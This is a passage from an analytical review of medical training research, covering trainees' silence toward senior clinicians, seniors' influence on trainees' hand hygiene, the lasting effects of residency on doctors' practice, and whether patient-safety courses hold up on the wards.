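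The Austrian students also had mixed feelings about their wards. They gave 5.0 out of 7 to the statement that they could rely on the shift supervisor when they had difficulties, but 3.8 to the statement that the culture made it easy to raise safety concerns. Seniors can be willing to help and still dislike being corrected, so how content trainees are doesn't reliably show whether they would stop an unsafe procedure.

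If trainees stay silent because they fear the reaction, their silence should depend on who made the mistake. Two surveys tested this by keeping the lapse the same and changing the rank of the person responsible. Rohit Samuel and colleagues at Monash University in Melbourne asked 209 students whom they would remind to clean their hands, as Infection Control Today reported in 2012. In the United States, William Martinez and colleagues asked 837 interns and residents at six medical centres whether they would speak up when someone broke sterile technique while inserting a central line (a catheter that runs into a large vein). Murphy's *To err is human. To speak up?* summarises the American results.

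| Person making the mistake | Australian students who would give a reminder about hand hygiene | American interns and residents who would point out the break in sterile technique |
|---|---|---|
| Fellow student | 83% | Not asked |
| Nurse | Not reported | About 90% |
| Intern | 30% | About 90% |
| Resident | 16% | About 90% |
| Registrar (a senior trainee) | 9% | Not asked |
| Attending | 6% | About 60% |

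Unwashed hands carry the same bacteria at every rank, but the students' willingness to speak up drops with seniority, most sharply between a classmate and an intern, who may have been a student the year before. The American doctors' willingness changes little until the person they would be challenging is an attending. Both groups seem to speak freely to equals and juniors and become cautious with those above them, although the surveys differ in too many ways to compare their percentages directly.

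Martinez and colleagues added a second scene, in which a colleague keeps reading and sending text messages while seeing new patients. Only 9% of the interns and residents would have said anything to an attending who did this. Even among those who thought the patient was at high risk, only 20% would have spoken up, compared with 71% for the break in sterile technique. Martinez argues that people see texting as deliberate and attribute it to character, so a remark about it feels confrontational. A surgeon whose sleeve brushes the table may not have noticed, so anyone can point it out without giving offense.

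In the same survey, 71% of those who had seen a safety breach in their latest month on the wards said they had raised it with the person involved. Surgical trainees were more willing than others to speak up in both scenarios, which is surprising given that Martinez and Lehmann found surgical residents more likely to expect harsh treatment for their own errors. The most common reason for hesitating over a safety breach was not wanting to get someone else into trouble, so some silence protects a colleague but leaves the patient at risk. The survey relied on self-reports, and fewer than half of those invited replied.

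### Will this person grade me?

Barron Lerner's *In a Hospital Hierarchy, Speaking Up Is Hard to Do* describes a student who said nothing after watching a resident apparently lie to the attending about a blood test. She explained that she had given the resident the benefit of the doubt because he was a good doctor, then sheepishly added that both he and the attending would be grading her.

Grades are the most obvious part of the hidden curriculum here, because a school writes the grading form and decides who fills it in, but they seem to matter less than one might expect. Only 5% of the Monash students said they worried about the effect on future job assessments. The main reason they gave was reluctance to question senior staff, with 74% saying they were reluctant to question consultants, though this comes close to restating the behaviour rather than explaining it. Gold's students at Yale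 also mentioned grades less often than the fear of upsetting the team.

Students may play down their worry about grades because it sounds selfish, or they may have stopped noticing it. But qualified staff, who don't get clerkship grades, stay silent too. Schwappach and colleagues had earlier given the same questionnaire to staff at the hospital in Graz, and more than 40% said they had stayed silent in a critical situation, compared with 56% of the students. Srivastava's two physicians were also long past clerkship grades. If a school stopped having ward staff grade students, some students would probably speak up more, but much of the silence would remain.

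### Experiments in simulated operating rooms

Many researchers describe these fears as a lack of psychological safety. *You are not allowed to break down* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2026) takes the term from the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson, who used it to mean a team's shared belief that members can ask questions or admit mistakes without being humiliated or facing retaliation from the others. Edmondson found that teams with more psychological safety did more of the things that help people learn, and performed better as a result.

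Surveys are consistent with this account but cannot establish it. In Graz, students who rated the climate on their ward more highly also said they were more likely to challenge the attending. The climate may have given them courage, or confident students may both speak up more and get on better with their seniors. Separating these explanations requires an experiment that changes only the senior's behaviour.

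In *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up*, Barzallo Salazar and colleagues (2014) taught 55 medical students a simple task on a keyhole surgery simulator: burn the tissue, then cut it. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube. The researchers randomly assigned 28 students to a surgeon who followed an encouraging script, with lines such as "Your opinion is important." The other 27 heard lines such as "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." The operation was otherwise identical. At one point the surgeon told the student to cut without burning first.

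The researchers counted a student as having spoken up only if the student questioned the instruction and did not cut. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students (82%) spoke up, compared with 8 of 27 (30%) in the discouraged group. The groups did not differ significantly in personality, stage of training or sex.

This study is the best evidence in the field that a senior's manner causes silence, because students were randomly assigned to a surgeon. It also rules out ignorance as the main explanation, since every student had just learned the correct order. The whole difference came from a few sentences spoken by a surgeon the students had no long history with.

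It is less clear why those sentences had the effect they did. "Save questions for next time" is an instruction as well as a discouragement, so some students may have been obeying it rather than fearing a reaction. The trial also had no group with a neutral surgeon. Barzallo Salazar and colleagues conclude that a discouraging environment makes trainees speak up less often, but it could equally be that most students keep quiet by default and the encouragement led more of them to speak. If discouragement is the cause, a hospital would have to restrain its rudest surgeons, but if silence is the default, it would have to get all the ordinary ones to invite questions. Martinez invites them by starting each spell as an attending by telling the team that everyone is prone to lapses and that they are expected to speak up.

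A later trial tested ordinary rudeness. Practical Patient Care, a trade magazine, reports that researchers at three American centres randomly assigned 76 anaesthesiology residents to a normal or a rude operating room, where each treated a simulated patient who was bleeding internally. An actor played the surgeon. Cheney, in *Incivility in Operating Rooms Associated with Diminished Clinical Performance*, describes the rudeness as everyday behaviour, such as being impatient or calling people by their job instead of their name. The researchers analysed 67 recordings and found that 91.2% of residents in the normal room performed well enough to pass (about 31 of 34), compared with 63.6% in the rude one (about 21 of 33).

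The residents who met the rude surgeon communicated less well, as one would expect of people avoiding someone unpleasant, but they also did worse at vigilance, diagnosis and managing the patient. The trial did not count how many residents held back a warning, so it isn't direct evidence about speaking up. It suggests that rudeness can make trainees less likely to notice that there is anything to warn about.

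The residents were mostly unaware of this. Those in the rude setting rated their own performance about as highly as the others did, even though more than 65% of them thought the atmosphere had harmed the team. Surveys of trainees would miss this effect, because residents cannot report staying silent about bleeding they never noticed.

### How much depends on national culture?

Most of this evidence comes from the United States, Australia and Austria. People sometimes attribute silence in hospitals elsewhere to a national habit of respecting elders, and two articles from 2026 are relevant to that explanation.

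Jan, Ul Abideen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 final-year medical and dental students at a private college in Multan, Pakistan, for *Shared System-Level Drivers of Unprofessional Conduct During Clinical Rotations*. One student said the first and last rule of the wards was "The senior is always right, even when wrong", and that students had learned that reporting a mistake was dangerous. Another quoted a rebuke telling a nurse to set up the drip, be quiet and not think, because she was not a doctor.

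One Austrian student commented, "No student would ever dare to speak up to a doctor on his failure." Students in Multan also gave reasons that have little to do with respect for elders. Consultants were away at their private clinics, and one doctor had to see more than 25 patients in a morning before giving a lecture. One student said that more people would come forward if there were a truly confidential system and they saw even one case where speaking up led to change. The interns and residents whom Martinez surveyed in the United States chose almost the same remedies, with evidence of meaningful change first and a way to report anonymously second.

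Zhou and colleagues' article on psychiatry training in China presents a theory rather than new data. It is about trainees who hide fear, grief and exhaustion, so it has little direct bearing on unsafe seniors, but it offers a useful account of how silence could become a habit. A trainee meets something frightening, perhaps a violent patient, and tries to talk about it, but a senior brushes it off or a colleague goes quiet. After this happens enough times, the trainee stops trying, and may eventually stop admitting the feeling even privately. Something similar might happen with safety concerns. In Graz, students who had held back concerns before were less likely to expect to speak up next time, though a lasting trait such as shyness would produce the same result.

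Zhou and colleagues think that worries about losing face may make it harder for trainees in China to admit uncertainty to a supervisor. But they warn against blaming Confucian tradition, since benevolence and responsibility for others are also Confucian values and the tradition can support a kind mentor as easily as a forbidding one. They also point to differences between generations and institutions within China.

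In *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate*, a survey of Ibero-American medical and nursing students, about four in ten of those with clinical experience had stayed silent when they saw a risky situation. The barrier they mentioned most often was fear of a bad reaction from professionals or mentors. In Graz, by comparison, 43% had stayed silent at least once in the past month when they had information that might have prevented an incident.

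So the pattern doesn't require a strongly deferential national culture. Such a culture may well make the authority gradient steeper, but nobody could measure that from 16 interviews at one college, with no comparison group, or from a theoretical article. A better test would put students in several countries through the same simulated operation and compare how many in each country cut.

### The case for deference

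A respectable argument for staying silent is that juniors are often wrong. They know less and see only part of the case, so what looks like a mistake may be a deliberate choice they have not yet learned about. Somebody also has to be in charge. If a patient is bleeding, debating the plan may be more dangerous than following a slightly worse one, and the attending is responsible for the result either way.

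The 18 surgical residents interviewed for *Young surgeons on speaking up* (2016) described a tension between accepting that the supervisor has the final say and putting the patient first. Whether they voiced a concern depended partly on how much they knew, how strong the evidence was and how much harm the patient might suffer, which are all good reasons to speak or hold back. It also depended on how approachable the supervisor was, which is a poor reason because it doesn't change the danger to the patient.

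Deference to expertise also cannot explain the hand hygiene results. If trainees kept quiet mainly because seniors know better, they would speak most freely about simple rules that everybody knows. Yet only 6% of the Monash students would have reminded a consultant to clean their hands. Trainees can also speak up without undermining a senior's authority. The surgeon who hears "shouldn't we burn first?" still decides what happens next, but with more information. In the trial by Barzallo Salazar and colleagues, speaking up meant asking and not cutting, and a surgeon with a good reason needs only a few seconds to give it.

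The harder objection is that if a hospital encourages warnings, many will be false alarms. Wachter imagines a young ward clerk who notices that a patient called to the operating room has no consent form in the chart. The surgeon is eminent and bad-tempered, and the schedule is full. The clerk holds the patient back for ten minutes to check, and it turns out that the paperwork was mixed up but the patient was the right one.

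Suppose such a clerk is right only once in 20 times. Preventing one operation on the wrong patient would then take 20 checks and 200 minutes of delay. Most hospitals should accept that gladly, and Wachter cites a case in which a patient underwent an invasive heart procedure meant for someone else. The trade-off is much worse for the clerk, who is embarrassed 19 times for every success, and each success benefits a patient who may never know about it. A trainee can therefore have good reason to stay silent even when speaking up would be better for the patient. Telling trainees to be braver doesn't change that, which may be one reason a workshop did not make practising anaesthesiologists speak up more in *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2015).

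The case for speaking up does depend on how much harm a delay could do. A ten-minute pause does little harm before a planned operation but could be fatal during a haemorrhage. A surgeon who faces constant unfounded objections may also stop listening to the valid ones. In an emergency, it makes sense for juniors to warn briefly and then follow the attending's decision.

In less urgent cases, the hospital can change what happens to the clerk afterwards. Colleagues might snigger at her over coffee, or the surgeon might thank her for stopping when she wasn't sure. When Wachter described the case to about 1,000 people at a patient safety conference and asked how many worked somewhere that would thank her, about five raised their hands.

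## How strongly does seniors' behaviour shape what trainees do, and for how long?

Asking a senior to wash his hands takes courage, and few of the Melbourne students said they would do it. A trainee who says nothing when the attending walks past the sink can still wash their own hands, which takes no courage, and an observer can count how often trainees do so.

Hand washing is a good test of how much seniors' behaviour matters because medical and nursing schools all teach it, everyone has the skill, and the rule is the same for a professor and a first-year student. Researchers can also observe it on real wards, whereas studies of disclosure or speaking up mostly rely on trainees' own reports or simulated operations. Observers count "opportunities", moments when guidelines call for clean hands, such as before and after touching a patient, and work out how often staff clean their hands at those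 moments.

The observers need to be inconspicuous. *Do physicians clean their hands?* (2016) compares two counts from the same weeks at a Toronto teaching hospital. The hospital's auditors recorded clean hands at 84% of opportunities. Two students on clinical placements, whom the researchers had secretly trained as observers, recorded 50%. The difference between the counts was larger for nurses than for doctors, perhaps because nurses stay on one ward and learn to recognise the auditors.

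### When a senior does not wash

Lankford, Zembower and colleagues (2003), in *Influence of Role Models and Hospital Design on the Hand Hygiene*, studied whether more sinks would improve hand hygiene. Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago was moving to a new building with a sink in every patient room. Observers followed staff into rooms before and after the move and recorded 721 opportunities for hand hygiene during or after care. Compliance fell from 53% to 23% after the move. Lankford and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including a rise in admissions, the unfamiliar layout and the loss of hallway sinks.

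They also recorded who else was in the room and ranked staff from attendings at the top, through residents, nurses and technicians, to cleaners and porters. When someone of higher rank was present and did not wash their hands, staff washed theirs at 12 of 89 opportunities (13%). In all other situations, staff washed their hands at 246 of 632 opportunities (39%).

Lankford and colleagues express this difference as an odds ratio. The odds of washing are the number of times staff washed their hands divided by the number of times they didn't. With a non-washing senior in the room, the odds were 12/77, or 0.16. Otherwise they were 246/386, or 0.64. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 0.2.

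An odds ratio of 0.2 means that the odds fall to one fifth, though people often misread it as "one fifth as likely". The percentage-point drop depends on the starting rate. If half the staff would normally wash, the odds are 1, or one wash for every miss. Multiplying by 0.2 gives one wash for every five misses, which is one opportunity in six, so compliance falls from 50% to about 17%.

The raw comparison could mislead if, for example, seniors were more often present when nobody was touching the patient. Lankford and colleagues therefore adjusted for patient contact, glove use, invasive procedures, the building and whether the person had washed on entering. When they counted peers as well as seniors, the odds ratio for hand washing was 0.4, which corresponds to a drop from, for example, 50% to about 29%.

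Separating seniors from peers again shows that rank matters. Compared with someone who entered a room alone, the adjusted odds ratio for washing was 0.4 beside a peer who did not wash and 0.2 beside a senior who did not. The paper's abstract applies the 0.2 to both seniors and peers, but the detailed results show that it applies only to seniors. The estimate for seniors is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.5. If 50% of people washed when alone, that interval would mean that between 9% and 33% washed beside a senior who did not.

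These results apply only indirectly to students. Lankford and colleagues left medical students out of this analysis because they had observed few of them and could not decide how to rank them. Many of the juniors in the study were nurses working beside a doctor.

### Does a good example help as much as a bad one hurts?

In Chicago, a senior who did wash their hands had no detectable good effect. The odds ratio was 0.8, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.3, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, which later studies did find.

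*Getting doctors to clean their hands* (Haessler, Bhagavan and colleagues) studied nine internal medicine teams at a Massachusetts hospital in 2010. Each team had an attending, three residents, a medical student and a pharmacy student. The researchers secretly asked a research assistant who was already observing the teams' bedside rounds to record hand hygiene as well. The Toronto study also looked at trainees working with and without an attending. *The Impact of Role Models on Hand Hygiene Compliance* (Dombecki, Shah and colleagues, 2015) covered nearly 3,000 hand hygiene opportunities on four wards over two weeks. Becker's Hospital Review gives the figures in *Study: Following the hand hygiene leader*.

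| Study | Whose hands | Senior cleaned hands | No senior present | Senior did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haessler and colleagues | Team members entering a patient's room | 66% | Not reported | 42% |
| *Do physicians clean their hands?* | Trainee doctors | 80% | 57% | 19% |
| Dombecki and colleagues | Staff in groups | 71% | 57% | 29% |

The middle column shows how trainees behave on their own. Compared with that baseline, trainees' hand washing in Toronto was 23 percentage points higher with a good example and 38 points lower with a bad one. In the study by Dombecki and colleagues, it was 14 points higher and 28 points lower. The Toronto figures give an odds ratio of about 0.18 for trainees washing their hands with a non-washing attending compared with no attending. This is close to the 0.2 from Chicago, although the Chicago study was done in another country 16 years earlier.

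A senior's bad example seems to influence trainees more than a good one. One explanation is that trainees already know they should clean their hands, so seeing a senior do it teaches them nothing new, but seeing a senior skip it suggests that they can too. In Toronto, trainees cleaned their hands at 56% of opportunities when an attending was present and 57% when none was, because the good and bad examples cancelled out. A hospital that sent attendings to the ward more often, without changing what they did there, could expect little improvement in hand hygiene.

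### What trainees know and what they do

Barroso, Caceres and colleagues (2016), in *Hand hygiene of medical students and resident physicians*, surveyed 111 students and 169 residents at Stanford University. Knowledge of hand hygiene did not significantly predict how well respondents said they practised it, but their experiences did, some predicting better behaviour and others worse. On scales from 0 to 1, residents scored higher than students on knowledge (0.80 against 0.73) but lower on self-reported behaviour (0.45 against 0.55). Both groups thought that a working gel dispenser and seeing attendings with good habits would influence trainees most.

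Only 28% of those invited replied, and the Toronto audit gives reason to doubt people's accounts of their own hygiene. But observers have found a similar gap. Snow, White and colleagues (2006), in *Mentor's hand hygiene practices influence student's hand hygiene rates*, watched 60 nursing students on the first and thirtieth days of a clinical placement. On both days, the best predictor of whether students cleaned their hands was whether their mentor did. Afterwards, 47 of the students filled in a questionnaire about their commitment to hand hygiene, their belief that it was necessary and their ability to do it. They scored in the high 90s out of 100, but their observed hand hygiene rate was low.

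The formal curriculum had taught these students the rule well enough to pass an examination, and they believed in it. The mentor's influence was already strong on the first day, before they could have formed a habit, so they were probably adjusting to the mentor and had not yet learned a new standard.

Snow and colleagues also found that students who had never worked in health care before cleaned their hands significantly more often on day 30 than on day one, which counts against the idea that time on the wards steadily worsens trainees' behaviour. Haessler and colleagues, by contrast, found that students had the highest compliance on their teams, and took this to mean that doctors learn bad habits during training. But they compared different people at one point in time, and a student with one patient to examine has more time to wash than a resident with a dozen.

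### What a shared rush could explain

When an attending and a trainee enter a room together and both skip hand hygiene, the trainee may be responding to the same circumstances rather than copying the attending. Both may skip it because a patient is choking, the round is an hour late or the dispenser is empty. An observer would see what looks like imitation even if the trainee never looked at the attending. Lankford and colleagues mention time pressure as one possible explanation of their results.

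Data from the Toronto study allow a rough estimate of how much one shared circumstance, patient isolation, could matter. Staff of all kinds cleaned their hands at 75% of opportunities with patients isolated because of an infection, compared with 47% for other patients. Suppose attendings had always washed for isolated patients and never for others. If trainees responded to isolation as staff in general did, their rates would have been 28 points higher when the attending washed than when the attending did not, even without imitation. The actual gap was 61 points, so isolation could account for less than half of it. Other circumstances, such as emergencies, might account for more, but the study did not record them.

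Staff wash their hands more often after touching a patient than before. Haessler and colleagues found 70% compliance on leaving an encounter and 52% on entering. They think this is because washing afterwards protects the doctor, while washing beforehand protects the patient. Combining the two measurements could make this pattern look like imitation, but they analysed them separately and found that the attending's behaviour mattered for both.

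The researchers also saw some team members leave a patient without cleaning their hands, notice the attending behind them doing it, and go back to do it too. A shared rush can't easily explain this, because they had been under the same time pressure a few seconds earlier.

The attending's own influence is harder to isolate. Others were also more likely to clean their hands when the first person through the door did (64%, compared with 45% when that person did not). The attending was often first or second in line, so Haessler and colleagues could not separate the two effects, and they said that doing so would take a controlled experiment. The study covered only nine teams, so a few attendings who ran careful teams in every respect could also have produced much of the difference. Researchers could not ethically tell a random group of attendings to stop cleaning their hands, but they could send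 reminders to a random half of attendings and secretly watch the trainees, who would get none.

The randomised simulated operation run by Barzallo Salazar and colleagues showed that a few sentences from a surgeon can change what a student does. Some of the hand-washing gap is therefore probably due to seniors' influence, but how much is uncertain, and the 61 points in Toronto are best treated as an upper estimate.

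### Where obstetricians trained

The hand-washing studies measure an influence that can change from one patient to the next. If a trainee goes back to washing as soon as a careless attending leaves, the harm is limited to that attending's rounds. The influence matters much more if the trainee becomes an attending who doesn't wash. Researchers call a lasting effect of the place of training on later practice "imprinting", and most of the evidence for it comes from large sets of hospital and insurance records.

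In the best-known study, Asch and his colleagues collected records of 4.9 million deliveries in Florida and New York between 1992 and 2007 (Asch, 2009, *Evaluating Residency Programs by Whether They Produce Good Doctors*). The 4,124 obstetricians responsible had trained in 107 residency programmes. The researchers counted major complications for the mother, such as tears, heavy bleeding and infection, and adjusted for differences between the patients and for the doctors' sex and experience. They then ranked the programmes by how their graduates' patients had fared.

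Women whose obstetricians had trained in the best fifth of programmes had a complication rate of 10.3%, compared with 13.6% for the worst fifth. This difference, about one additional complication in every 30 deliveries, was present long after most of these doctors had left the hospital that trained them.

Some of this gap comes from the method. Ranking programmes by complication rate and then comparing the top with the bottom will show a difference even if training has no effect, because some programmes will happen to have produced a few poor doctors. The average programme contributed only about 39 doctors, so a few could affect its ranking. Programmes that did well on one kind of complication tended to do well on the others, which suggests that the rankings were not just noise in the records. But a few poor doctors could also produce this pattern, since a clumsy or careless obstetrician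 may well cause more complications of every kind.

Assessing a programme through its graduates was also new at the time. *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* covered 97 studies, and only this one linked where doctors trained to how their patients fared later.

### Better training or better trainees?

A programme may produce excellent graduates because it trains them well or because it admits excellent students. Asch calls the first the training effect and the second the selection effect, and remarks that a patient choosing an obstetrician has no reason to care which is responsible. But for anyone who wants to know what wards teach, distinguishing the two is the main question.

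Asch and his colleagues used scores from the national licensing examinations, which most doctors take near the start of residency, to test whether the best programmes did well only because they attracted the most able students. If so, adjusting for the scores should have shrunk the differences between programmes, but the rankings hardly changed. Asch suggests that residency may matter more than what doctors bring to it, or that the examinations may be poor at measuring clinical ability. The scores were complete for only 74% of the doctors. They also measure little about temperament, and a careful student might both prefer a careful programme and have fewer complications wherever she trained.

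Graduates' later workplaces could also explain part of the gap. If one programme's graduates mostly take jobs in understaffed hospitals, their patients will have more complications even if the training was good. Asch and colleagues report adjusting for whether a hospital trained residents, but not for which hospital it was.

*The Role of Physician Training in Racial Disparities in Maternal Healthcare* (Kissel and Roy, 2025) avoids this problem by using the timing of natural labour, which nobody can schedule. Hospitals draw up obstetricians' shifts weeks ahead, so a woman who goes into labour gets whoever is on duty. Within one hospital, this comes close to assigning patients to doctors at random. Kissel and Roy removed scheduled caesareans from their data and compared obstetricians from different residencies who were working in the same hospital in the same month. As a check, they tested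 whether a patient's characteristics predicted where her obstetrician had trained, and found almost no connection.

Their data came from Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and included about 2.9 million deliveries by 9,633 doctors from 272 residencies. They measured complications partly with the list that Asch and his colleagues had developed. Where doctors did their residency had only a small effect on complications and on how often they performed caesareans, for both Black and White patients.

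This seriously challenges the earlier result and suggests that part of Asch's gap reflected the hospitals where graduates worked. But it doesn't rule out imprinting. The doctors had finished residency up to three decades earlier, so an effect that was large at first and then faded would look small on average. Doctors who share a labour ward may also grow alike, in which case comparing them with each other will miss differences they arrived with. Kissel and Roy also acknowledge that they did not address selection into residencies. The ideal experiment would randomly assign doctors to residencies and then patients to doctors, but they could imitate only the random assignment of patients.

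Even residents who train in the same programme do not all practise alike. Chan, a health economist at Stanford, studied how these differences develop, using the near-random assignment of patients to teams of trainees at a large academic hospital. He suggests that obstacles to getting information play a major role. The average practice of a programme's graduates may therefore be a poor guide to how any one of them practises.

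### Spending habits and how they fade

Complications depend partly on a doctor's skill, but spending depends more on what the doctor considers normal, such as whether a patient with a headache needs a scan or a specialist. In *Spending Patterns in Region of Residency Training and Subsequent Expenditures*, Chen, Petterson and colleagues (2014) used claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, to study 2,851 family doctors and internists who had finished residency between 1992 and 2010. They grouped American regions by low, average or high spending and compared doctors by where they had trained.

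After adjusting for differences between patients, communities and doctors, Chen and colleagues found that doctors who had trained in high-spending regions spent about $522 (7%) more per patient each year than those who had trained in low-spending ones. According to George Washington University's *Doctors Trained in Higher Expenditure Regions Continue to Spend More* (2014), the gap declined steeply with time since residency, from 29%, or $2,434 per patient, among doctors within seven years of finishing to no statistically significant gap among those who had finished 16 to 19 years earlier.

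All the claims in the study came from 2011, so the apparent fading of the effect of training after about 15 years may not reflect change in individual doctors. The doctors with no detectable gap had trained in the early 1990s, and those with the largest gap had trained in the 2000s. The older doctors may once have differed just as much and then converged, or they may never have differed much because regions taught more similar habits in the early 1990s. Researchers would need claims from the same doctors at several points in their careers to tell which explanation is right.

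Most doctors also practise in the kind of region where they trained. Chen and colleagues found that about two thirds of those who trained in a low-spending region were practising in one, and about 60% of those who trained in a high-spending region had likewise stayed in that kind of region. Doctors who moved to a different kind of region are the most informative, because their training and their current surroundings influence their spending in different directions.

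Among doctors practising in high-spending regions, those who had also trained in one spent $1,926 more per patient than those who had trained in a low-spending region. This is a substantial difference, given that the American Medical Association's *Residency location affects physicians' spending patterns* puts the higher group's average at $9,482. The gap was $897 in average-spending regions and $533 in low-spending regions, where it could have been due to chance. The university's announcement says that doctors who trained in expensive regions go on spending more even after moving somewhere cheaper, but the evidence is weakest for these doctors. Doctors seem to find it easier to keep spending less among high-spending colleagues than to keep spending more among low-spending ones, who may question the need for a scan.

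### Judgment, skill and norms

*The association between residency training and internists' ability to practice conservatively* (Sirovich, Lipner and colleagues, 2014) examined whether internists who trained in regions with less intensive medicine had learned when to do less or simply did less for everyone. It used results from the American certifying examination for internists, which most take soon after residency. On some questions, the right answer is the least intensive option, such as waiting to see whether a symptom goes away. Doctors who had trained in less intensive regions were more likely to get these right, regardless of their overall medical knowledge. They could still choose aggressive treatment when a patient needed it, so they hadn't merely learned to do less.

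The wards seem to have affected these doctors more deeply than the mentors in Snow's study affected the nursing students. The students believed in hand washing but often didn't do it, whereas the internists differed in what they thought was right, even when sitting an examination with nobody senior in the room. Selection could also explain some of the differences among the internists, since cautious students may prefer cautious hospitals.

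Weng, Van Parys and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Regional Practice Environment Intensity and the Ability of Internists*, followed the same doctors over time, which Chen and colleagues had not done. They studied 2,714 internists who first sat the examination in 2002, then moved to a different region and sat a second examination about ten years later. Doctors who had moved to the most intensive regions did worse on the conservative questions than those who had moved to the least intensive, even when their first scores had been the same. The typical doctor ranked at the 44th percentile in the most intensive regions and at the 53rd in the least intensive.

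The effect is smaller than the percentiles suggest. Each examination contained about 16 of these questions, and by Weng and colleagues' conversion the difference is less than half a question. Doctors who wanted to practise intensive medicine may also have chosen to move to regions where others did. Scores on the whole examination also fell in the intensive regions, so some of these doctors may have been losing knowledge in general, perhaps because they were too busy to study. Still, the result fits the fading that Chen and colleagues found. Doctors continue to learn from where they work after residency, and working somewhere new can gradually undo what they learned before.

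It is less clear how far these findings apply to reporting errors, disclosing them and speaking up. The surgeons Bosk studied distinguished failures of skill from breaches of a norm, but complication rates reflect both. Hand washing is almost purely a matter of following a norm, but the studies of it cover only weeks or months. Spending and the examination questions fall in between, because knowing when not to intervene depends partly on knowledge and partly on what colleagues expect.

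*Assessing Correlations of Physicians' Practice Intensity and Certainty During Residency Training* cites research linking hospitals' conflict-of-interest policies, which typically limit gifts and visits from drug companies, to how their residents later prescribed drugs. These policies are part of the hidden curriculum rather than any one attending's example.

Norms might fade faster than skills. The Toronto trainees' hand washing varied greatly with the attending beside them, and a doctor who joins a ward where everyone files incident reports may start filing them within weeks. But people correct each other only for what they can see. New colleagues will notice if a doctor orders too many scans, but not if she keeps an error to herself. A habit of hiding errors could therefore outlast an expensive prescribing habit, although none of these studies measured this.

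## Does safety taught in class survive on the ward?

Seniors can strongly influence trainees without undoing what a course taught. To establish that the ward overrides the classroom, researchers have to show that students learned something in class, that they later lost it or stopped acting on it, and that the ward was the reason, since people also forget things with time. Evidence from Gold's students at Yale can't settle the question because they had been taught so little about errors.

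Nobody appears to have run the ideal experiment, which would teach safety to a random half of a class, send everyone to the same wards and secretly watch what each half did when something went wrong. Researchers have instead followed students for a year or so after a course, compared taught and untaught students who trained in the same hospitals, or tested courses in simulators.

### A year after the course

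The Missouri students in the survey Gold cites had taken a safety course the year before, and the survey was part of a study of how much of its effect had lasted. *Changing and sustaining medical students' knowledge, skills, and attitudes about patient safety* (Madigosky, Headrick and Nelson, 2006) describes the course, which used lectures, panel discussions and interactive sessions to teach second-year students about reporting, disclosure and the difference between faulty systems and faulty people. *Patient safety education for undergraduate medical students* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2011), a review of such courses, gives its length as ten and a half hours.

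The students answered a questionnaire before the course, at the end of it and a year later, and 53 of the 92 did so all three times. At the end of the course, they had improved on eight questions and on an overall knowledge score. Seven of those nine gains remained a year later, which is more than one would expect if the wards were undoing classroom teaching.

Seven other answers didn't change, and five got worse, either by the end of the course or during the following year. The ward can't have caused any decline that had already happened when the course ended.

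Of the 72 students who answered questions about their own conduct, more than half had used something they learned. Of the 55 or so who had seen an error, nearly half had told a faculty member, but only four or five students (7%) had filed a report. At Yale, about nine of the 68 students who saw an unacknowledged error told the attending. The course may have made the Missouri students more willing to speak to senior staff but done little to get them to file reports. However, the Yale question covered only errors the team had not acknowledged, which are harder to raise, and the two hospitals may have differed in other ways.

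Madigosky and colleagues had no untaught group for comparison, and they concluded that nobody knew how far the hidden curriculum had reversed the gains.

In *Changing medical student attitudes to patient safety*, Oates, Wilson and colleagues (2018) studied a larger group and a longer course. Students at four Australian medical schools had 16 hours of teaching over their first two years. They answered the same questionnaire before the teaching began, after each year of it, and 12 months after it ended, when they were well into their clinical placements. The analysis covers the 99 students who answered all four times.

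| Attitude (possible scores) | Before teaching | After one year | End of teaching | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in reporting errors (3–15) | 10.0 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Responsibility to disclose errors (3–15) | 10.3 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 10.2 |
| Patients can help to reduce errors (2–10) | 7.6 | 8.3 | 8.9 | 8.2 |
| Long hours cause errors (3–15) | 11.8 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 12.7 |

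Two years of teaching raised confidence in reporting by only 0.4 points, when individual students typically differed from the average by about two. Confidence then fell during the first year without teaching and ended slightly below where it had started. Taken alone, the fall would suggest that the ward overrode the teaching, but the teaching had added very little confidence to lose.

The belief that patients can help prevent errors is a better test, because teaching strengthened it substantially. A year later, more than half of that gain had disappeared, though students still scored higher than they had at the start. The belief that long hours cause errors grew stronger after the teaching stopped, perhaps because the students were now working longer days. Time on the ward can evidently reinforce a safety lesson when students see it demonstrated every day.

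The ward's influence is hard to tell from ordinary forgetting here. Students who forgot a course would drift back to their starting scores, while those whose ward taught the opposite might fall well below them. None of the scores in the table ended far below the start. Oates and colleagues considered using untaught students for comparison, but safety teaching had become too common for them to find any. The 99 students were also a small part of the 363 who answered the first questionnaire, partly because one school could match only one of its students to the earlier answers.

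Knowledge seems to last better than attitudes. Of the seven courses that Nie and colleagues reviewed, three included a follow-up, and students had kept their gains in knowledge in all three. At follow-up for a five-hour course in Aberdeen, students' knowledge had improved but their attitudes had not changed. Only one of the seven studies had a control group, and none tested whether its questionnaire gave reliable answers.

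Some safety courses may fail before students reach a ward. Another review, *Attitudes of medical students to medical leadership and management*, covers two teaching studies on students' attitudes to safety and describes mixed or negative effects in both. In one, by Goldie and colleagues (2003), students considering a whistleblowing case often relied on their personal values instead of the profession's agreed view.

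### Are older students less willing to report?

Many researchers have looked for an effect of the ward by comparing students in different years of the same school. In *Medical Students' Insights Towards Patient Safety*, Alshahrani, Alswaidan and colleagues (2021) write that students become less willing to report errors as they advance, and suggest that they learn to fear speaking up in a strict hierarchy. Their own survey of 301 students in Riyadh gives this claim little support, because the significant differences they report are between the sexes and between age groups, on other parts of the questionnaire.

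Better evidence comes from Germany, where Kiesewetter and colleagues found that final-year students were less confident about reporting errors than students in the first five years. But *Patient Safety in the Eyes of Aspiring Healthcare Professionals*, the review that describes this result, covers 16 studies that compared year groups. Five found better attitudes among more advanced students, three found worse attitudes, three had mixed results and five found no difference. If wards everywhere eroded students' attitudes to safety, their results should be more consistent.

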